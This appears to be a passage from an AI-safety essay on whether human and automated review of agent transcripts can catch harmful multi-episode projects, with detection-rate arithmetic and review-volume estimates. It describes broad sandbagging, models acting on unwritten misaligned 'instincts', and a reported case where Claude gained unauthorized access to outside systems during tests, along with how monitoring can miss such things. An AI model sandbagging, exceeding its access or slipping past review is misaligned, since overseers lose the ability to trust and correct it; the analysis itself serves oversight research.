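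If a human directs the project, none of the models needs a long-term goal. They only have to do the pieces, and a piece may look harmless to a model that can't see the whole. Training models to have no long-term goals of their own would therefore not prevent this kind of misuse. Refusals that take the wider project into account, control over access to dangerous tools, and monitoring across episodes would protect better. A standing instruction in a scaffold raises the same problem, except that the person who wrote it may no longer be involved or may not have foreseen where it would lead.

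The claim that short episodes rule out a catastrophic project is stronger when no person wants the catastrophe, because the project then depends on a lasting disposition in the weights or an aim that spreads through notes. A collection of narrow services with neither could still cause accidents, but it would be unlikely to resume a harmful project after someone blocked it. Evidence that models lack stable goals across interactions is therefore reassuring about catastrophes that no person intends. In 2025, METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals of this kind. Its main reservation was that a model might act on misaligned "instincts" without writing them down in its reasoning.

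Broad sandbagging is an intermediate case. A consistent bias in the weights would be enough to produce it, even if no instance had a plan. The bias wouldn't adapt to obstacles, so developers who noticed the pattern might be able to correct it. But the pattern would be hard to notice, because each piece of weak research could pass for an ordinary mistake.

### Whether people can review the records in time

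A defender of the original argument could accept that episodes combine into long projects and reply that chaining exposes them. One instance has to pass information to the next, usually as text, and each handoff gives the scaffold a chance to stop and ask for approval. A long project offers many such chances. If reviewers read a random fraction *s* of all episodes and recognize a suspicious one with probability *r*, their chance of catching at least one of *m* suspicious episodes is

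$$1-(1-sr)^m$$

Reviewers who read 1% of episodes and recognize every suspicious one they read would have a 95% chance of catching a project with 300 suspicious episodes. If they recognized only one in ten, the chance would drop to 26%. If the project had only three suspicious episodes, the chance would be 3% even with perfect recognition. A longer project is therefore easier to catch only when many of its episodes look suspicious on their own. Otherwise, reviewers have to connect episodes that each seem ordinary.

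People could review some large projects in full. The C compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. At ten minutes a session, reading all the records would take 333 hours, so about four people working full time could finish in the same two weeks. But in November 2026, a thousand agents wrote about two billion tokens in 28.7 hours while formalizing Fermat's theorem. A person reading 40,000 tokens a day would need 137 years to read them all. Lean checked the mathematics, so nobody had to read the records for that purpose, but it would not have detected an agent misusing its machine.

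*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person reading one flagged transcript per minute would have needed about 77 working years to finish.

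The wider scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, so automated review can cover a volume that people can't. But the reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, withheld from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Competition adds pressure to review less. If METR is right that detailed review can take more than a tenth of the time it takes to write the code, a company that wants its research to go more than ten times as fast will have to give up much of that review.

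Reading records afterwards also can't undo an irreversible step. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and its safeguards include ways of blocking actions as well as monitoring afterwards. Requiring a person's approval only for irreversible steps would keep the number of decisions manageable, but it would work only if someone identified those steps beforehand and the agents couldn't bypass the approval. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.
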